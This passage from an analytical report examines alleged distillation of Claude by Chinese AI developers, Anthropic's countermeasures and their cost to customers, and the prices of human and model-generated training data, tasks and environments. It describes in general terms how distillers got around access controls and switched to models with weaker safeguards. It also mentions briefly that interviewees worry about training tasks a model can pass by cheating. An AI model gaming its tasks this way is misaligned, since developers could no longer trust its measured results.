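China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba also did not immediately comment on Anthropic's September report (Internazionale, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

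Lambert doesn't dispute that some Chinese developers broke the rules, but he doubts that copying is crucial to their post-training. Using another model's output well is a research problem in itself, and reinforcement learning needs attempts generated by the model being trained, which developers can't copy from Claude. Training on copied traces first may still give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

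In a second essay, Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". Some Chinese developers are getting around access controls, and Lambert wants that stopped, but fears that the phrase will discredit all distillation, an ordinary method that universities and companies need. Lambert has a stake in this, as a builder of open models that depend on synthetic data.

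The blog Interconnected explains the copying as a way to make up for missing data. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers and found no equivalent of Scale AI, Surge or Mercor, the companies that pay software engineers and consultants to produce and judge training data for American developers. On this view, American developers pay people for the kind of data that some Chinese developers extract from Claude. The two sources may serve the same purpose, but expert work can add human judgement that no model has yet been trained on, whereas a Claude trace mostly passes on Claude's existing knowledge.

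The same author expected independent companies to depend on copying more than large technology groups, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi do not fit this prediction well, unless consumer data is a poor source of agent traces. The blog also mentions a Chinese researcher who is fond of Common Crawl, the public web archive, which suggests that the copied material supplements web text.

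In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand mention other possible reasons for Chinese developers' progress: growing access to chips, lower costs, fewer customers to serve and more purchases of outside data. They acknowledge that outsiders can't tell how much each matters.

Benchmark trends don't separate these causes either. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so the gap widened during the campaigns' first year, though it might have widened more without them.

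### Defences and their cost to other customers

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

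Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so extraction by a method it doesn't recognise would make the fall look larger than it is. The defences leave final answers and tool calls visible because customers need them. A student model can still learn from those, though probably less well than with the full reasoning.

Distillers can also turn to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on copying the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu considered weaker. A 90% fall in distillation at one company could therefore mean a much smaller fall overall.

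The rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also create problems for legitimate developers. Agent software often edits a conversation during a task to shorten a long history, add a reminder or change the available tools. Such an edit can now cause an error on recent Claude models. Developers can instead let Anthropic drop the earlier reasoning, but the model may then write many more tokens, which customers pay for. The rules apply to API accounts opened since August 31, 2026, and to all API accounts using the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers other ways to make the common edits, and Claude Code users don't have to change anything.

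Anthropic also blocks requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, fewer than 0.1% of these blocks are false alarms, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24. If the same rate applies to legitimate requests, a developer that sends 10 million could have up to 10,000 blocked. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic and given up meaningful revenue as a result.

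The US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, which would deliberately contaminate the data. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why, and any model later trained on a public collection of those answers might inherit the faults.

### Terms of use, proposed laws and open teachers

Anthropic's terms forbid unauthorised distillation, and the agencies say the Chinese companies' access violated American companies' terms of use. Such terms have existed for years, but Lambert wrote in February that nobody had taken action against smaller model builders for breaking them. Fraud or stolen credentials would raise separate legal questions, whatever the user did with the answers.

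The US government has taken only limited measures so far. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models, Lawfare reports. It promised to share information, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. In June, the government had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but Uren reports that it held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of Lambert's second essay, mentions bills in Congress, an executive order and committee oversight, including measures aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

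The technology writer Ben Thompson has proposed nearly the opposite, a US law that would treat collecting training data as fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Willison (2026) quotes the proposal in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* and sees it as an answer to the hypocrisy of developers that train on unlicensed data but forbid others to train on their models' output. Legally, such a law would treat training on a competitor's output much the same as training on web text.

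A developer can already use many open-weight models as teachers if the models' licences allow it. The agencies' list of Moonshot's sources includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that doesn't forbid training on its output. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects open teachers to become more common and to weaken the argument that open models depend on the Claude and GPT APIs.

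Distillation also makes it harder to trace where an ability came from. NVIDIA fine-tuned its midtrained models mostly on runs by Zhipu's GLM-5.2. If Zhipu did train GLM on Claude's reasoning, some of what GLM learned from Claude may have reached an American model, even though NVIDIA broke no terms.

### What later Chinese releases could reveal

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Researchers can test this on later releases if they compare more than overall scores.

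If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude's traces, then once defences restrict access to them, their models should fall behind most on long agent tasks, which the campaigns targeted, and less in areas with good open teacher models. For example, a developer's models might trail the best American model by 5 points on agent tests and 3 on mathematics before the defences, and by 12 and 4 afterwards. The agent gap would have grown by 7 points and the mathematics gap by 1, so about 6 points might be due to the lost traces. Newly written tasks would be best for this comparison, because leaked answers could hide a decline.

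The estimate would be wrong if something else, such as a shortage of runnable environments, affected agent work more than it affected mathematics. Comparing developers that Anthropic has accused with similar ones it hasn't would help test the estimate.

The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret. Developers may have stored enough exchanges to train several generations of models, and a model already trained on Claude's outputs can generate training data for its successor. They could also have switched to distilling a less protected model. A Chinese model that clearly beat every available American model on agent tasks would be more informative, because the extra ability would have to come from the developer's own tasks, filtering or RL.

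Interconnects lists two Chinese releases from October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. Both came out within two months of Anthropic's first restrictions on new accounts, so their developers could have trained them on data collected before the restrictions. Models trained mainly on data from 2027 would be a better test of the restrictions.

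## Prices, interviews and company accounts on what the data cost

A developer that doesn't copy a competitor's traces has to produce or buy data. Contracts for this data are private, so outsiders rely on job advertisements, interviews with anonymous insiders and a few financial documents. Many published figures come from sellers, who benefit if buyers believe good data is expensive.

### Hourly rates and the price of a preference label

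AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that data suppliers advertise to workers. On December 4, 2026, it listed 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median for mathematics and science was $90 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24. Medians for English-language work ranged from $12 to $160 across suppliers. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about the workers, cites an advertisement offering copywriters $45 or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 for civil rights attorneys.

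Typical earnings are much lower than the top rates suggest. Mercor, a large American supplier, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day per contractor, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, so its customers pay roughly $1.50 for each dollar the contractors receive.

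Suppliers often hire people by the hour for a mix of tasks. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces a Mercor recruiting e-mail for generalists who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output. Because these workers are paid by the hour, the cost of a preference label depends on how long a comparison takes. The table combines advertised rates with assumed comparison times and Mercor's ratio of price to wages.

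| Comparison | Hourly rate | Minutes | Buyer's cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choice between two chat answers | $12 | 2 | $0.60 |
| General writing, with fact-checking | $45 | 10 | $11 |
| Mathematics or science | $90 | 15 | $34 |
| Law, at one of the highest rates | $300 | 30 | $225 |

A million labels would cost $600,000 at the lowest of these prices and $225 million at the highest. Paying more for accurate labels can make sense. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, a label that is right 90% of the time carries 2.8 times as much information as one that is right 75% of the time, so it is worth up to 2.8 times the price.

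A high price doesn't guarantee that the money reaches a skilled worker. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese article on the data trade, describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan per item, or about $7 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan per item, and a second contractor passed it on at 12 to 15. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, 3% to 6% of the original price.

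The buyer usually checked only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the contractors did the first 5% carefully and used a script to fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer checks items from the beginning of the file. If 95% of the items are padding, a random sample of three will contain no padding only once in 8,000 deliveries, although the reviewer must be able to recognise padding.

Some Chinese developers now recruit professionals through their own platforms. Alibaba and ByteDance offer 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) for a task that can take hours, and keep broad rights to reuse the work, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

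### Tasks, environments and recorded traces

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at companies that build RL environments and at model developers. Several said a task, meaning a prompt and a way to grade the result, costs $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

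Environments add to the cost. A working copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, at about $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 per task and the simple website copy adds $67. Coding environments more often contain just one task, but setting up a repository is relatively cheap.

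Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also give a price of $20,000 per website and estimate that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Three hundred would cost $6 million. They say that OpenAI buys each website once, reuses it for later models, and feeds records of earlier runs back into midtraining. They also report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train V3.2. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying that many tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million, which helps explain why developers automate the work where they can.

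Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A supplier would therefore need four or five non-exclusive customers to earn as much as it would from one exclusive customer. A buyer that pays the lower price may be training on the same tasks as its competitors.

*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, in The Information, reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, have criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denies that the company helps those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*).

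Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about tasks that a model can pass by cheating. They also wanted tasks to be suitably difficult, with a model succeeding in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. Finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't using a chatbot. One researcher said many suppliers have a model quickly write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

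The best public price figures for recorded traces come from China. People in the industry told Huxiu that sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a trace of user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a piece of work recorded in full. Sellers base their quotes on what an expert normally earns and how long the work takes, then add the cost of building software, checking for errors and writing rubrics, some of which have more than a hundred criteria.

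These are quoted prices from unnamed sources, and buyers may pay less. The price also doesn't show that a person did the work. According to Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by 虎嗅网, many small suppliers sell mostly synthetic data. Some have a model produce browser and computer-use traces through free accounts, which costs them almost nothing.

### Mechanize's estimate of computing costs

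Mechanize sells RL tasks to model developers. Its argument for expensive tasks, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, set out, is that a developer spends so much computing power on each task that saving money on the task itself makes little sense. They assume that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens, priced at the $15 per million that xAI charged for output from Grok 4. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, and the developer reuses the task in five training runs:

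500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

The 500,000-token figure was a forecast for the following year. Erdil and colleagues estimated about 100,000 tokens per attempt at frontier tasks in August 2025, which gives a total of $480 over five runs. Their figure for SWE-bench Verified is 20,000 tokens, which gives a total of $96.

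List prices probably overstate what the computing costs. Erdil and colleagues defend the $15 as an opportunity cost, because xAI could have sold the same computing power to customers. That is right only if customers are waiting for it. If the machines would otherwise be idle, the relevant cost is that of running them. R&D World cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70%, and later exceeded 85% for Opus 4.8. A 70% margin would reduce the $2,400 to $720 and an 85% margin would reduce it to $360, though xAI's margins may differ.

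The estimate also applies the output price to every token, although many tokens in an agent's run are tool responses that the model only reads. But it leaves out the cost of repeatedly reading earlier text and of updating the model's parameters.

The more computing a task requires, the smaller the advantage an expensive task needs over a cheap one to be worth buying. With $2,400 of computing, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the more expensive task has to teach the model at least 36% more. With $360 of computing, the totals are $460 and $1,360, and it has to teach almost three times as much. Mechanize's argument is therefore strongest for long tasks on busy machines, but even there it doesn't show that more expensive tasks are better.

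### One model-written trace and one human recording

To compare the two kinds of trace, suppose that the task, its software and its verifier already exist. The agent works for 50 rounds. In each round it writes 600 tokens and receives 1,400 from its tools, so the finished trace has 100,000 tokens. Writing costs $15 per million tokens and reading costs an assumed $3 per million. Before each round, the model rereads everything so far:

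2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.45 million tokens

One attempt in four succeeds. The calculation leaves out the initial instructions and the cost of running the software.

For the human recording, an expert does the same task in two hours at $90 an hour, and a second expert spends half an hour checking it at the same rate. One recording in five is unusable. The supplier charges 1.5 times what it pays the experts.

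| | Model-written trace | Human recording |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $0.45 for writing + $7.35 for reading = $7.80 | $180 |
| Check | Automatic, counted as free | $45 |
| Cost per usable trace | $7.80 × 4 = $31 | $225 ÷ 0.8 = $281 |
| With the supplier's share | $31 | $422 |

The human recording costs $422, about 14 times as much. That price is near the top of the range Huxiu reports for traces of user behaviour and well below the price for fully recorded work, so the assumptions aren't obviously unreasonable.

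Rereading accounts for most of the model's cost, and the cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. A trace with 10 such rounds instead of 50 would cost $0.36 per attempt, about 1/22 as much. If the provider charged a tenth of the reading price for text the model had already processed, the 50-round attempt would cost $1.37 and a usable trace about $5.50.

At full reading prices, a model-written trace becomes more expensive than a human recording when fewer than about one attempt in 54 succeeds. Human recordings are therefore most competitive on tasks that the model almost never solves, which are also the tasks where a person's decisions are most likely to add something new.

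Including the cost of the task also changes the result. If the developer buys a $1,000 task and gets one successful model run from it, that trace costs $1,031. Recording a person's ordinary work requires no artificial task, so it still costs $422. But ten successful model runs on the same $1,000 task lower the average cost to $131 per trace, although a model will probably learn less from them than from runs on ten different tasks.

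At these prices, replacing web text with traces would be very expensive. If the developer masks tool responses, the student learns to write 30,000 tokens from each trace, so it would take 1.1 billion traces to match the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its larger model. Those traces would cost $464 billion if people recorded them and $34 billion if models wrote them, or $6 billion with the discount for repeated text. Even with ten traces per task, the developer would also need 110 million tasks, about a hundred times as many as IQuest Research built. At $200 each, the tasks would cost another $22 billion.

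### Data budgets and computing budgets

Developers spend heavily on data, but far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 story in The Information that said Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the next twelve months. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D computing in 2026.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
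| OpenAI, research and development of all kinds | 2025 | About $19 billion |
| OpenAI, training (its own forecast) | 2026 | Up to $19 billion |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Anthropic, RL environments (under discussion) | Year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| Mercor, sales to model developers | First half of 2026 | About $560 million |
| Zhipu, R&D computing | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million |
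| MiniMax, R&D computing | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million |

*OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) attributes the 2025 figure for OpenAI to audited accounts that the Financial Times obtained. The 2026 forecast comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The two amounts are equal by coincidence, since the 2025 figure isn't limited to training. Anthropic's figure comes from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The Mercor figure is the 91% of the company's revenue that 茄子 attributes to developers of foundation models.

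At its first-half rate, Anthropic would spend about $18 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2026. Spending $1 billion on environments would be 5.6% of that. Their share of research spending is probably higher, because the $18 billion likely includes the cost of answering customers' requests. It could also be lower, because the $1 billion is a budget under discussion and Anthropic may spend less.

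Data spending is larger relative to computing costs if the comparison counts only the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If OpenAI's share were still about 10% in 2026, its final training runs would cost $1.9 billion, and a $1 billion data budget would be more than half that amount.

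Developers also pay for some data out of their computing budgets, such as traces written by a teacher model and pairs labeled by an AI judge. Comparing suppliers' invoices with computing bills therefore understates what developers spend on data, most of all for those that rely on models rather than people.

Estimates of China's spending on data differ. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). 虎嗅网 puts China's total budget for advanced data at 1 to 2 billion yuan (about $150 million to $300 million). Both figures can be right only if 虎嗅网's leaves out foreign purchases or simpler kinds of data.

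The Forbes figure averages $83 million for each of the six developers, more than half of what MiniMax spent on R&D computing in its last reported year, so data may take a larger share of the budget at smaller companies. But the six probably include much larger buyers than MiniMax, and computing budgets have probably grown since 2025. The figure also weakens the idea that Chinese developers copy Claude because they lack access to suppliers like Mercor. Kourabi and Patel think Surge was already selling to Moonshot and Zhipu by January 2026.

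### Costs outside the invoice

Experts who produce the data bear some burdens that its price doesn't reflect. Ifeng published the story of a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who lost content-marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project. She had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and nobody told her whose model the work was for. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed.

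A supplier that can stop and start work like this doesn't have to pay people between projects, which keeps its price down. The arrangement may also lower quality, because someone who expects a project to end suddenly has little reason to spend unpaid time learning what the customer wants. Barber and Denain's interviewees already found contractors hard to motivate.

Security failures add another cost. In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through its software supply chain. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that a class action followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, describes Meta as a customer that Mercor lost because of the breach. Other buyers evidently stayed, because Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier. In November,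 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Confidentiality can matter even without a breach, since a developer's data orders show what it is trying to improve. After Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025, several other developers mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta couldn't see the data they wanted most, according to Kourabi and Patel.

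A developer that trains on faulty data loses the money spent on computing as well as the purchase price. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a $1,000-per-task order are broken, about the share that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, and training takes $2,400 of computing per task. If the developer finds the faults only after training, each good task costs $3,400 ÷ 0.7 = $4,857. If it finds them before training, each good task costs $1,000 ÷ 0.7 + $2,400 = $3,829. Checking the data first is therefore worth up to about $1,030 per good task.

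Buyers don't always check so carefully. 虎嗅网 describes developers that inspect a sample by eye or try the data on a very small model, and says the same batch may help one company's model but not another's. A purchasing manager told the publication that companies with an approved data budget prefer to spend it. The article also repeats a report that some suppliers promise shares to people who influence purchases. Where that happens, a high price is poor evidence that the data improved a model.

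Several developers are moving data work in-house to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their plans private. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for human data, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. As this spending moves to developers' payrolls, outsiders will find it harder to separate from the rest of the research budget.
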